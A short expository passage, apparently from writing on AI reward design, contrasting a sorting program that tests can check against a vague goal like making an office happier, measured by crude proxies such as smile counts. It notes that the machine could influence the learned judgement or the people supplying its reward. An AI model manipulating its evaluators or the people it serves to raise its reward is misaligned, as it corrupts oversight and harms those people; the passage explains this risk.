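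Tests can evaluate a list-sorting program almost completely, so the judge only has to look for tricks. If a machine is asked to make an office happier, the only useful fixed tests may be crude ones, such as a count of smiles. The rest of the reward would have to come from learned judgement or from the people in the office, and the machine could influence both.
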